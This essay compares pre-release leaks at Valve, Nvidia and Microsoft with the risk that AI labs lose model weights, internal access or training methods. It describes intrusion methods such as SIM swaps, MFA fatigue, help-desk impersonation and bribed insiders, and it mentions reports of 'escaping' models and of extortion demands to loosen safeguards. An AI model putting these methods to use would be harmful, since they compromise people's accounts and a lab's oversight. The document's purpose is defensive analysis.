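# Pre-release software leaks in gaming and technology as analogues for AI labs

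## What an unreleased product consists of and who inside a company can reach it

A pre-release leak occurs when a product, or the material behind it, gets out before its maker offers it to the public. Game studios have dealt with such leaks for decades. An intruder copied the source code of *Half-Life 2* in 2003, and another posted footage of the unfinished *Grand Theft Auto VI* in 2022. AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now hold unreleased products too. They may be able to learn from thefts of unreleased games and software how they might lose an unreleased model. That depends partly on what each kind of company holds before release and who inside the company can access it.

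An unreleased model is one that a lab has trained and may use internally or share with chosen partners, but has not offered to the public. In February 2026 Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, listed its internal-only models in a risk report and rated none of them above Claude Opus 4.6, its best public model at the time. By August it had a "Model 2", which appears to be more powerful than Mythos, the top of the company's range, according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic had no plans to release it. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen unnamed sources in reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at both labs are debating whether to keep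 future models internal permanently. It seems safe to say that a gap exists, but sources involved in that debate are not the best judges of its size, and the step up to Model 2 was smaller than the one before it.

A game studio nearly always means to sell the game it is making, so a thief takes something the public would have had in a year or two anyway. An AI lab may never release a model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) describes models that a company uses internally before selling them, and others that stay inside the company for their whole lifetime. A lab has to guard a model it never releases for as long as the model is worth stealing.

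### What each company holds

A game in development includes source code, the human-readable text from which a program is made, and art, such as characters, landscapes, animation, music and recorded voices. Programmers combine the two into builds, which are runnable versions of the game, often unfinished, and a busy studio may produce a new one every day. Testers record footage to show colleagues a fault. There are also plans, including scripts, level designs, budgets and release dates. These materials are kept in different places, from the code repository to the chat channels where staff share video clips. Some are on public-facing servers. Fortune (2026) noted that Epic Games and Nintendo have had pre-release images and in-game assets leak from content delivery networks, which keep copies of files close to users, and from staging servers, where a company tests material before it goes live.

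A lab's most valuable single asset is its model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, though the numbers mean little to a person reading them. Anthropic describes its own weights as "multi-terabyte". The lab also has everything it used to produce the weights, including training code, data, notes on failed and successful experiments, and extensive internal discussion. Reuters, in a story that The Indian Express carried in late 2026, reported that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, called a monorepo, and had kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting site GitHub and in the workplace chat program Slack. OpenAI told Reuters that the weights are not in the monorepo and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict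 access controls.

A lab can keep its model weights in one heavily secured place, but it cannot do the same with what its staff know. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. An insight may be a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code or a trick that fits into a few sentences. The same recipe often exists in code, in an internal document and in the memories of a few people, and a thief needs only one of these. Experts consulted for the study pointed out that somebody could give away even a transformative idea in an overheard phone call.

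### Three ways to lose a model

A lab can lose a copy of the weights, control over who uses the running model, or the secrecy of how it made the model. Each loss calls for different defences and gives the thief something different.

A thief who steals a model's weights, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain, can run the model immediately and can also fine-tune it, meaning train it a little further for a new purpose, without doing any research. Stolen knowledge takes longer to use, but it can be used to build models, and a good method carries over from one generation to the next. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole it before publication would have had no model to run, but would have had a way to make every later model more usable. Without computing power, data and skilled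 engineers, however, a thief can do little with a stolen method except sell it.

The pace of improvement in methods gives a rough measure of what such knowledge is worth. The RAND team reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. A thief who gained two years of progress in methods, or three halvings, would need roughly an eighth of the computing power. This is an average over the whole field and does not measure the value of any single secret, which may be worthless within weeks if a rival finds it independently.

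Unauthorized use of a running model is a different kind of loss. The intruder can keep the model's answers but loses access to the model once the lab closes the account. Labs also rely on this property in ordinary business. VentureBeat quoted an October 2023 OpenAI post stating that the company gave third parties access to its most capable models only through an interface, so that weights and source code stayed under its control, and that it shared unreleased weights only with Microsoft, its technology partner. This arrangement protects the weights but does not stop someone with a working login from misusing the model.

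An internal login may also be more valuable than a customer's, because it can give access to models with fewer safeguards. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists configuration among the ways internal use differs from public release. Transformer (2026), in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, describes one such configuration, the "helpful-only" variant, which researchers use for evaluations and which lacks the public version's guardrails. The research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that labs have often put no safeguards on internal models. Outsiders have little means of checking how often this happens, or at which labs.

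| Loss at an AI lab | Nearest equivalent in a game studio | Where the two part |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | A stolen build | A build runs on a home computer or console; a large model needs costly hardware |
| Use of the running model | A login to a closed test of an unfinished game | The player sees the game early; the user of a model gets work done |
| Knowledge of how the lab made the model | Source code, tools and design documents | Code and art are enough to rebuild the game; training code without vast computing power gives no model |

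The analogy is weakest in the middle row. A studio worries about an uninvited tester mainly because that person might record and post what they see. An intruder with access to a lab's model may do all the damage in an afternoon by using it for help with something dangerous, without posting anything online.

The rows also overlap, since access to one item can expose another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. Use of a model can also lead to knowledge if the lab has connected the model to its own files. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes an internal OpenAI agent that lets employees ask plain-language questions about information in Slack messages and Google Docs. An intruder with an employee's login to such a tool would not need to know where the information was stored.

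### Why so many people have access

A studio has to let people play a game before it is finished. Programmers need the current build to check whether their changes broke anything, artists need it to see their work in motion, testers need the whole game, and translators and marketing staff need large parts of it months before launch. The same is true of most software. Transformer describes in-house stress-testing of unreleased products as normal in Silicon Valley and elsewhere.

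Labs also test unreleased models on their own staff. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reported that monitored internal use revealed behaviour that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. Labs have a second motive that studios lack, because they can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists coding, research assistance, evaluations and the generation of training data among the tasks that labs give to internal models. Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely in the later stages of its development, and the company put their average productivity gain at a factor of four. That figure is self-reported and deserves some suspicion, but even a gain half that size would make it very hard for a manager to stop a team from using the company's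 best model.

AI labs also share information partly out of habit. The field grew out of universities, where researchers discuss their work openly, and Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that culture because it attracts people and produces ideas. Many secrets are also useless unless shared, because engineers and IT staff cannot apply a new training method that only its inventors may read about. But the RAND team observes that each additional employee or contractor who works with an insight adds to the risk of losing it.

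Employees may get a model before outside testers have finished with it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked five labs about the order of testing and internal deployment, and at least one answered that external safety tests ended only after broad internal deployment. The number of people "broad" covers is unknown. Charnock and colleagues recommend that labs disclose, among other things, the approximate number of staff with access, their seniority and any tiers of access.

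Employees usually reach an unreleased model through ordinary tools. The model's weights sit on servers with the specialised chips that large models need. A program there loads the weights and receives requests at an endpoint, a network address that lets people and programs use the running model without holding its weights. Employees can send requests from a chat window, a bot in the company's workplace chat or a coding assistant in their terminal, and a script can send thousands in an hour. To offer staff an unreleased model, a lab needs to do little more than add its name to the menu of models and set which accounts can select it.

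Access can differ by type of secret. Anthropic announced in 2026 that it would give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems. Model architectures, the internal designs of the models, stayed off limits because the company saw a high risk of leaks, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* in Hindustan Times.

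### The stages of a theft

Most thefts of this kind come apart into entry, reach, copying and use, with outside parties as a possible complication at every point.

Getting in usually requires a credential, which is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, a key, or a token that the computer keeps after login. A token works like a festival wristband, which lets in whoever is wearing it without another ticket check. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof besides the password, such as a texted code. It fails if the victim gives away that proof too, for instance by reading the code to a caller who claims to be from the bank. Such a call is social engineering, which means getting access by deceiving people instead of defeating software. MFA is phishing-resistant when the holder cannot pass the second proof on to an impostor. Anthropic uses hardware keys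 that work only with the genuine web address, so a fake login page can't be used to collect the second proof.

An account's reach is what an intruder can open after getting into it. The principle of least privilege should limit that reach. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it in its glossary entry *least privilege* as restricting users' access to the minimum that their assigned tasks require. Anthropic applies the idea to its model weights by having a second employee approve requests for access. The principle is less effective at limiting access to the running model. If researchers are assigned to do research with the strongest model available, hundreds of them may need access to it.

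Contractors, suppliers and partners add ways into a company's systems and increase what someone who gets in can reach. They often work in a vendor environment, meaning computer systems run by an outside firm with access to the company's data or products. The company then depends on that firm's security as well as its own.

Exfiltration is copying data out of an organisation without permission. The original stays in place, so nobody misses it. Anthropic caps the rate at which data can leave its sensitive systems, so that taking several terabytes would be slow and easier to notice. It also rejects attempts to operate on sensitive resources from outside approved networks, even when the credentials are valid. These controls are part of its programme for protecting model weights. The bandwidth cap would hardly slow the theft of something small, such as a page of research notes or the answers to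 forty questions.

Finally, the type of loss determines how well a company can stop a thief from using what was taken. A lab that finds an outsider using its endpoint can cancel the credential and end the access within minutes, though this doesn't undo whatever the outsider has already learned or done. The lab can't disable a copy of the weights on somebody else's machines, or stop a competitor from using a method it now understands.

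## Entry through a poorly guarded network: Half-Life 2, 2003

In 2003 a young man in southern Germany broke into the network of Valve, the studio near Seattle that was making *Half-Life 2*, and copied the unfinished game. Valve had a team of 84 and was spending more than a million dollars a month on the project. The first *Half-Life* had won more than fifty game-of-the-year awards, and fans had been waiting for a sequel since 1998. Gabe Newell, the co-founder who ran Valve, had promised to release it on 30 September 2003.

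### What Valve noticed

On 2 October 2003 Newell confirmed on a fan forum that the source code circulating online was real. Kotaku's *That Time A German Hacker Leaked Half-Life 2's Source Code* reproduces his post. Valve compared traffic on its mail server with his travel schedule and worked out that someone else had been using his email account since about 11 September. Soon after that date, his PC began to malfunction. He found no virus, so he wiped the hard drive and reinstalled everything, but suspicious activity on his webmail continued for another week. Around 19 September somebody copied the "source tree", the complete set of source code files.

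*The Final Hours of Half-Life 2*, Keighley's 2004 feature based on interviews at the studio, gives a clearer account of how Valve came to suspect an intruder. The drive light on Newell's PC kept flashing at odd times, even after he had wiped the disk. He asked his staff whether they had seen anything strange, and nobody replied. Then a private email between him and one of his programmers turned up on the internet. Newell changed his password and thought that would solve the problem. When he looked further, he found unfamiliar software on his machine, and then similar software on at least 13 computers in the office. He went round telling people to disconnect and pulling cables out of the walls.

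By then the intruder had what he wanted. The code was public by 2 October, when Newell confirmed the leak. Willison (2003), in *Outlook not so good*, wrote on 3 October that it had leaked the day before, "all 100 MB of it", so Keighley's date of 4 October must be a slip. This first release was not playable. The law firm Pinsent Masons, citing the BBC, noted that it had the sound system and the physics engine but no graphics or levels. A playable version followed on 7 October, with parts of the demonstration Valve showed at the E3 trade fair in May.

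### Two accounts of the entry

In his post, Newell blamed keystroke recorders, programs that log what a person types, including passwords, which he had found on several machines. He suspected that they had arrived through a flaw in the preview pane of Outlook, Microsoft's email program, and that someone had adapted them for Valve, since ordinary antivirus tools did not detect them. He called the Outlook theory speculation, but a day later Willison described it as "almost certainly" the cause.

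The other account comes from the intruder, Axel Gembe. He gave it to the journalist Simon Parkin, who published it in the games magazine Eurogamer in 2011 as *The Boy Who Stole Half-Life 2* and retold it in his book *Death by Video Game*. Most later retellings draw on the feature or the book. eTeknix's *Hacker Apologises for 2003's Half-Life 2 Leak* treated the book as Gembe finally speaking out, but several of its quotations match, almost word for word, those that the podcast Malicious Life takes from the Eurogamer feature. The book therefore adds little independent support, since both it and the feature report what Gembe told Parkin.

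Gembe said he looked for web servers where Valve might keep information about the game. The network seemed reasonably secure from outside, but he learned a good deal about what was on it from a badly configured name server, the directory that matches machines' names to their addresses. He found a server in Valve's range of addresses that belonged to another company, Tangis, which worked on wearable computers. It was so poorly secured that a stranger could run programs on it. He used it to obtain a set of scrambled passwords and recovered the originals "in no time", which gave him what he called "the keys to the kingdom".

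| Point | Newell, October 2003 | Gembe, then and later | How far it is settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First way in | Gives none; suspects Outlook for the recorders | Another company's open server | Gembe's word alone |
| Passwords | Recorders captured them as staff typed | He cracked a stored set | Both may be true |
| Start | Mail access from about 11 September | About six months in the network | Newell's date may mark only the first trace |
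| Source code | Someone copied it about 19 September | He copied the main version | Agreed |
| Publication | No explanation in the post; in 2004 he blamed the intruders, once Valve had found them | Somebody else | Unresolved |

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Newell explained the recorders by the Outlook flaw, but someone already inside the network could have installed them later, through that flaw or another way. The dates can fit too. Gembe told Newell by email in February 2004 that he had been in the network for about six months. If he meant the six months before Valve disconnected its network, he got in during the spring of 2003, and for most of that time nobody followed up on any trace he left.

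It is well established that Gembe broke in. He described the intrusion to Valve staff by phone in March 2004, and his account fitted the evidence Valve already had, according to Malicious Life, which quotes letters and emails from the case. The Escapist's summary of the same call mentions scanning software and remote exploits, which fit his later account better than they fit the explanation that he used a booby-trapped email. The details are less certain. The claims about the neighbouring company's server and the easily cracked passwords rest on what he told Parkin years later, and Kotaku Australia noted that Valve declined to comment on the 2011 feature. Gembe may have enjoyed making the break-in sound easy, and Valve would have found a hole in Microsoft's software less embarrassing than one in its own network.

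### Six months inside

Once he had passwords, Gembe could read Newell's mail, design documents and notes on the game's progress, and he told Parkin that getting the source code was easy too. Valve kept so many development branches, or parallel versions of the game, that he could not look through them all and took only the main one. It would not run on his computer until he changed the code, and then it wasn't much fun. The leaked material also included about 1,300 maps, according to *Development of Half-Life 2* on the fan wiki Combine OverWiki.

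So access to Valve's network seems to have given access to nearly everything Valve was making. *Game Biz Mystified by Code Theft* (Ratan, 2003) reported that this surprised people in the industry, who said game companies were so terrified of piracy that they often stored code and art on machines with no internet connection.

Gembe did not try to sell any of it. *Half-Life* was his favourite game, he wanted to know how the sequel was coming along, and inside information would have given him status among the fans he talked to online. This helps explain why he stayed so long, since there was something new to read every day. He had, however, already written malware to steal the licence keys of games he couldn't afford.

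He has always denied putting the code online, but his accounts differ. In eTeknix's summary of the book, he admits to bragging and says he gave the code to someone who promised to keep it private. According to Malicious Life, he claims that members of a gaming group eavesdropped on one of his chats and then used his route into Valve. No evidence at his trial connected him with the publication. Newell told Keighley that the intruders released what they had because they knew Valve had found them.

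### The hunt and the fake job interview

Newell's forum post asked fans for help and gave an address for tips. Eight months later he praised them. Rainier (2004), in *Arrests Made In Relation To 'Half-Life 2' Source Code Theft*, quotes him as saying that gamers had tracked down those involved within a few days. His claim has some support. One person who answered the appeal had talked to somebody calling himself "ef-Ago" who claimed responsibility for the break-in, and Gembe used the nickname Ago. Fans also sent the FBI transcripts of online chats about the hack. But months passed without an arrest, and the breakthrough came from Gembe himself.

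On 15 February 2004 Gembe emailed Newell under the name "Da Guy", apologised, and attached two unpublished files from Valve's network as proof, one of them a plan for the E3 demonstration. He also asked for a job. In a letter that March, which Malicious Life quotes, the US consulate in Frankfurt named him as the likely sender based on details in the emails. American investigators already knew of him because the Secret Service had an open case over Agobot, malware he had written.

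Newell played along while the FBI prepared a trap. Gembe grew impatient with the slow replies and at one point remarked that he could already have taken over Valve's file server through an unpatched flaw. If he was right, the studio was still vulnerable about five months after the theft.

On 26 March four Valve employees interviewed Gembe by phone. They asked first about programming and then about how he had got into the network, which he was eager to explain. Valve then invited him to Seattle, where the FBI planned to arrest him at the airport, but he never made the trip. The Register's *Half Life hacker refused FBI sting bait* (2008) and The Escapist both report that Gembe declined the invitation. Keighley, writing within months of the events and with Newell as his source, says that the German authorities objected to Valve luring one of their citizens abroad and decided to make the arrest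 themselves. Keighley's account is probably more accurate, since Gembe had been keen enough to ask whether his father and brother could come too.

Armed police arrested Gembe at his father's house in Schönau on 7 May 2004. They first asked him about Sasser, a computer worm he had nothing to do with. Another young German had written it, and police raided that man's home at the same time. Gembe talked freely about the Valve break-in. The judge gave him two years' probation, taking into account his cooperation, his difficult childhood and his efforts to reform. According to Graham Cluley's *Agobot malware case redux*, the trial took place in 2006, and prosecutors had trouble proving how much financial damage Gembe's malware had done. American prosecutors also indicted him in October 2008, but over the Agobot malware rather than the Valve break-in.

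### What the theft cost Valve

Valve told the FBI that it projected 250 million dollars in lost sales from the leak. Malicious Life calls this an exaggeration, which seems fair. Newell had once hoped to sell 15 million copies in three years, for more than 700 million dollars in revenue, so the projected loss was about a third of a very optimistic forecast. It was also more than six times the 40 million dollars that the game cost to make. The leaked version was free but unfinished, and probably few people treated it as a substitute for the finished game, which sold over 12 million copies.

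It is unclear whether the leak delayed the game, which was already behind schedule. On 7 October WorthPlaying (2003) reported that an executive at Vivendi Universal Games, the publisher, had blamed the theft for a four-month delay, to April 2004. Valve did not confirm this. Newell later admitted that it had been "pretty obvious" by July that the game would miss September, and on 29 July Vivendi told retailers to expect it for the holidays instead. Valve kept confirming the September date in public until late August and gave it up only on 23 September, more than a week before the code appeared.

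Newell's admission is believable because it reflects badly on him. He had let fans keep expecting a release date that he knew was wrong. His account also fits the state of the game, whose levels still had large gaps at Christmas 2003. The team could not play it from beginning to end until March 2004, and about a thousand bugs remained in July. *Half-Life 2* came out on 16 November 2004, more than thirteen months after the promised date.

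The theft accounted for some of that time. Newell told Keighley that Valve lost "a fair amount", mostly because the shaken team lost focus for several weeks, and much less because anyone had to rewrite code. At a million dollars a month or slightly more, the lost time cost perhaps a few million dollars. The greater damage in October 2003 was to Valve's credibility. Anyone who downloaded the leaked version could see that the game had been far from ready, and whoever released it added a note calling the E3 demonstration a fake. Some fans suspected that Valve itself had leaked the code to excuse the delay, but Keighley dismisses this.

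### A lab in Valve's place

If Gembe's account of how he got in is right, the weak point was a machine that bore another firm's name and had no obvious connection with the game. An AI lab can guard its stored weights closely and still have a server like that somewhere on its network. The damage then depends on how much else an intruder can reach from it.

The long stay may be the more worrying part for a lab. Someone who read its researchers' mail and notes for six months could learn a great deal about how it trains its models without moving a large file. Valve noticed Gembe because a light flashed and a stolen email appeared online. A thief who wanted the methods for himself would have had no reason to publish the email.

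Gembe's curiosity would carry over to AI labs as well. Many people are intensely curious about unreleased models, and a lab that plans only for spies and extortionists could overlook someone who just wants to see the next model first. Such a person has little use for the weights but might be happy with a login and a few screenshots to show his friends. In one version of Gembe's account of the leak, he handed over the code, which suggests that such a person's good intentions would count for little once he had shared what he found.

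Other parts of the story are dated. A cracked password was apparently enough to open most of Valve's network. At Anthropic, an intruder would also need an employee's hardware key, though the key would not protect against a flaw in a forgotten server. The remedy Ratan's insiders had in mind, keeping code on machines with no internet connection, was feasible for a studio of 84 people but would be very hard for a lab whose staff use the unreleased model all day.

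## Entry through people and login systems: Lapsus$ at Nvidia and Microsoft, 2022

Axel Gembe got into Valve in 2003, by his own account, through a neglected server and cracked passwords. Many companies have since added a second proof of identity to their logins, which should make a stolen password much less useful. In late 2021 and 2022, a group calling itself Lapsus$ got past such logins at well-defended companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, which designs graphics cards and AI chips.

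The fullest account of how Lapsus$ operated is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The Board, a panel of American officials and industry experts that studied major cyberattacks, reported that Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members in April 2022, mostly in Britain and Brazil, and that some were teenagers. The group announced its attacks on a public Telegram channel with tens of thousands of followers, where it also advertised for employees willing to sell their access and ran polls on whom to attack next.

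Security researchers first tracked the group under the name Lapsus$ between September and December 2021, though someone had used the name to claim attacks as early as June. Lanterman (2023) dates the group's first attacks to 2019, which is probably a mistake. According to the Board's report, 2019 is when the FBI began seeing a range of criminal groups targeting suppliers.

Lapsus$ said its only motive was money. The FBI told the Board that it had found no evidence that anyone paid the group a ransom and knew of no sales of stolen data, but other experts said that some victims did pay. Researchers also suggested notoriety, amusement and politics as motives. Notoriety and amusement would make its members fairly similar to Gembe, who wanted to impress the people he talked to online.

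### The Board's evidence

The Board consulted nearly 40 organisations and individuals and reviewed about 130 public sources, but it had no power to compel anyone to cooperate. Of the 12 organisations it approached that attackers had targeted, six took part, four declined and two never replied. The chair and deputy chair urged Congress in their opening letter to give the Board limited subpoena power.

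The Board named victims only if they agreed or if their names were already public. Its report lists the Nvidia and Microsoft thefts as attacks on "a technology company", and only the footnotes show which is which. The Board also did not try to determine which attacks Lapsus$ itself had carried out. Because members moved between groups, it studied a wider set of attackers with similar habits, and Lapsus$ may never have used some of the methods in the report. The report is therefore better evidence of how such attacks generally work than of how any particular one happened.

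### Ways past a login

A login system identifies a user indirectly, from a few pieces of evidence. The attackers mostly got in by passing these checks as someone else rather than by breaking them.

The simplest way in was to buy access. Some criminals spread infostealers, malware that copies passwords and session tokens from infected computers, and others sell what it collects. The Board found that a few thousand dollars could be enough to start an attack on a well-defended company. A stolen token may let a buyer get in without the second proof that a password alone would still require, because the system assumes that whoever holds the token is the person who logged in.

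Microsoft (2022), which was already tracking Lapsus$ when the group breached it, found that the attackers also sometimes started with an employee's private accounts, which the employer does not control. People save work passwords in these accounts, or use a private email address or phone number to recover a work login. Their employers had assumed, perhaps without thinking about it, that an intruder could not reach the recovery address.

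Phone numbers were another weak point. Many logins send a code by text message, on the assumption that whoever receives texts at the number is the employee. But phone companies have to be able to move a number to a new SIM card, the chip that connects a handset to the network, for customers who lose their phones. In a SIM swap, an attacker has the victim's number moved to the attacker's card and then receives the codes. Companies that relied on text messages therefore depended on phone companies and their staff to keep attackers out. Lapsus$ did SIM swaps with accounts it had hijacked from phone company staff and contractors. It also offered insiders at phone companies as much as 20,000 dollars a week, while some shop employees did swaps for other criminals for 500 to 1,000 dollars.

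Other companies send a prompt to an app for the employee to approve. An attacker who has the password can trigger that prompt over and over, sometimes late at night, until the employee gives in. In a few cases, attackers also posed as the help desk in chat messages and encouraged employees to approve. The method works because the system's designers assumed people would approve only logins they had started themselves.

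A real help desk can be even more useful to an attacker, because its job is to restore access for people who have lost their usual proof of identity, and so it can undo the other protections. Microsoft described how the group gathered personal details and profile pictures, then had a caller who sounded like a native English speaker ask for new credentials. The caller could answer recovery questions such as a mother's maiden name. The help desk relied on the assumption, unsafe for a long time, that only the employee would know the answers.

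Finally, Lapsus$ paid employees of its targets, and of their suppliers and partners, to hand over a password and approve the authentication prompt, or to install software that gave the group control of a work computer. The login in such a case is genuine, and a second authentication factor cannot test the company's assumption that an employee who logs in is acting for the company.

The attackers relied less on software flaws to get in. The flaws the Board heard about were all well known and had fixes. Software flaws mattered more once the attackers were inside. One security company estimated that 40 to 60 per cent of Lapsus$ break-ins involved exploiting Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts.

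The attackers also searched for access details that staff had written down. They found administrator passwords in a spreadsheet, keys to cloud servers in Slack, and instructions for reaching source code in a company's internal guides. Employees leave such notes to help colleagues do their work, so an AI lab that encourages its researchers to share information probably has many of them.

### Nvidia: a terabyte, by the group's own count

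Nvidia learned of a breach on 23 February 2022 (Reuters, 2022). On 1 March it confirmed that an intruder had taken employee credentials and "some NVIDIA proprietary information" and had begun posting them online. The company told reporters it expected no disruption to its business, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*.

The group claimed much more, saying it had spent a week on Nvidia's servers, gained administrator rights and copied at least a terabyte, according to PC Gamer's *Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's hash rate limiter*. The data supposedly included schematics and the source code for firmware (the software that runs inside a graphics card) and drivers (the software that lets a computer control the card). These claims do not contradict Nvidia's statement, which gave no quantity. The Board put the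 amount released at about 150 gigabytes, so outsiders could have examined roughly a seventh of what the group said it had.

The breach also exposed more than 70,000 employee email addresses and scrambled passwords, according to *NVIDIA Data Breach*, an entry in Have I Been Pwned's public catalogue of breaches. Hackers later recovered many of the original passwords and shared them, which could have helped other people attempt break-ins.

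How Lapsus$ got into Nvidia is unclear. Nvidia did not explain it in its statement, and the Board described the theft but not how the group got in. Duo, a company that sells login security, names Nvidia among the victims of a group that often used social engineering, stolen credentials and SIM swaps. That is a fair description of the group's usual methods, but it is not evidence that the group used them at Nvidia.

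Instead of money, Lapsus$ first demanded that Nvidia remove a limiter from its RTX 30-series graphics cards. Nvidia had introduced the limiter in 2021 to slow the cards down when they were used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners had been buying up cards during a shortage, and Nvidia wanted to leave more for gamers. Lapsus$ threatened to release a folder of hardware files unless the company complied. According to Digital Trends, the group said the folder was 250 gigabytes.

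On 1 March the group changed its demand. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022) records that the group now wanted Nvidia to make all its drivers open source, so that anyone could read and reuse the code. Forkast quotes the demand, which covered Windows, macOS and other systems. When the extortion failed, the group offered to sell a bypass for the limiter for $1 million and a share of the proceeds. The Board could not find out whether anyone paid.

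The group also claimed that Nvidia had retaliated with ransomware, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm*. Nvidia said only that it had no evidence of ransomware on its own systems, which neither confirms nor refutes the claim.

Nvidia used the limiter, a piece of software, to hold back a card that could do more than the company wanted, and AI labs use safeguards to restrict their models in a similar way. A group with a lab's secrets might demand that the lab loosen those safeguards. Nvidia's refusal suggests that a company can resist such a demand, though the stakes would be higher if the group had a model's weights.

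Two of the smallest items Lapsus$ took from Nvidia may have done the most direct harm. They were code-signing certificates, which software makers use to mark their programs as genuine, so anyone holding them could sign their own programs as Nvidia's. By mid-March, criminals had used the certificates to sign malware. The Board also describes attackers using certificates from one victim to get malicious software past another victim's defences and switch off its security tools. Such a theft can therefore put many people at risk who have no connection with the company that lost the files.

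### Microsoft: one account and 250 projects

In March 2022 Lapsus$ announced that it had broken into Microsoft and taken source code. Later that week, Microsoft replied that the group had compromised a single account, which gave it "limited access", and that the activity had involved no customer code or data. Microsoft did not explain how the group took over the account, noting only that the tactics matched those it had seen elsewhere.

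The Board, citing press reports, said the group posted about 37 gigabytes of code from more than 250 projects. The files reportedly included parts of the code for Bing, Bing Maps and the voice assistant Cortana. Microsoft did not name the products in its own account.

If the figure is right, the account's "limited" access was still broad. It may have reached only a small fraction of what Microsoft owns, but that can still mean hundreds of projects. The account may have had such reach because programmers often need to read other teams' code, and letting them read it seems much less risky than letting them change it. However, read access is enough to steal code.

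Microsoft's security team was already investigating the compromised account when Lapsus$ announced the break-in, apparently before the group had finished copying. The announcement made the team act faster, and it cut the group off mid-operation. Valve had also taken its intruder more seriously after a private email appeared online. A thief who kept quiet at Microsoft would probably have had more time, though perhaps not much more, because the investigation was already under way.

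Microsoft also played down the loss. It wrote that it "does not rely on the secrecy of code as a security measure" and that someone viewing the code does not raise the risk. The underlying idea is Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows exactly how it works, as long as the enemy does not have the key. A company that follows this rule writes its code expecting attackers to read it, and keeps secret only what it can replace, such as passwords.

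This is a sound way to design software, but it offers only limited reassurance after a theft. That reassurance depends on the stolen code containing no passwords or keys, and Microsoft reported in the same post that Lapsus$ searched code repositories for them. Reading the code can also help an attacker find mistakes that its developers missed. Microsoft was speaking only about security and did not comment on what the code might be worth to a competitor.

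An AI lab could make the same statement about the program that checks its employees' logins, but not about its weights or training methods, because it cannot invalidate a stolen copy of either the way it can a stolen password. A lab's security therefore depends partly on keeping certain files secret, so even an account that can only read them is dangerous.

### Who kept the attackers out

Lapsus$ did not always succeed. The Board found that organisations with several mature layers of defence did best, either repelling the attacks completely or recovering quickly. It did not name or count these organisations.

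Organisations that used an app or a physical token as the second login factor fared better than those that relied on text messages. Hardware keys built to the FIDO standard were the most resilient.

| Second proof | How an impostor gets past it | The Board's view |
|---|---|---|
| Code by text message or phone call | Moves the number to another SIM card, or tricks the employee into passing on the code | Weakest; companies should move away from it |
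| App prompt that needs only a tap | Sends prompts until the employee gives in | Still open to fatigue and mistakes |
| Code from an app, or a number the employee copies from the login screen | Tricks the employee with a fake page or a phone call | Best stopgap for companies that cannot yet use keys |
| FIDO hardware key, or its built-in equivalent on a phone or laptop | Has to avoid the login, for example with a stolen token or a paid insider | Strongest |

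Resilient organisations were also quick to spot unusual activity on an account. An intruder with a genuine login looks much like an employee, so monitoring has to pick out small differences in behaviour. Costly security software on staff computers did not protect accounts against social engineering. The Board advised organisations to install updates, keep usable logs and set up the login system properly before buying anything advanced.

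Crisis planning also helped. Lapsus$ joined its victims' emergency calls and chat channels, and once took over a shared screen and deleted files while the victim watched. Organisations that had already set up a separate means of communication could discuss their response in private. Some also trained staff on realistic attacks. One used actual scam calls for practice, and another, which Lapsus$ had attacked, credited its training with getting employees to report suspicious logins.

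Phone companies could also protect numbers, at least for some customers. According to private Lapsus$ chats that the journalist Brian Krebs obtained, the group tried to use its access to an American phone company to get into accounts belonging to FBI and Defense Department staff, but failed because those accounts had extra protections.

The Board's findings on resilience deserve some caution because only six targeted organisations took part, and those that had defended themselves successfully had more reason to do so. A company that buys hardware keys probably also has a larger security team and better monitoring, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from the keys. The stronger argument for FIDO keys is that an employee who uses one has no code to read out to a caller, and the key does not work on a fake website.

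Keys leave other routes open, and companies had to deal with those separately. Some made logins expire sooner, which gives a thief less time to use a stolen token. One began checking identities by video before resetting a login. Others blocked computers they did not manage. The Board recommended that organisations ask for a fresh, phishing-resistant login before every sensitive action, and let each one decide what counts as sensitive. Copying weights at an AI lab clearly would count. Sending a question to an unreleased model is a harder case, because employees may do it hundreds of times a day and would soon lose patience with logging in each time.

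### After the arrests

City of London Police announced the arrest of seven people on 24 March 2022, two days after Microsoft published its account. Within a week, Lapsus$ declared itself "back from vacation" and posted a screenshot of stolen data. Researchers linked the group to further attacks that September, including the one on Rockstar, the studio behind *Grand Theft Auto*. Police arrested a 17-year-old from Oxfordshire the same month and a suspected member in Brazil in October. Lanterman notes that a court later found that an 18-year-old from Oxford had been a member, and that the teenager had leaked clips of an unreleased game while on bail.

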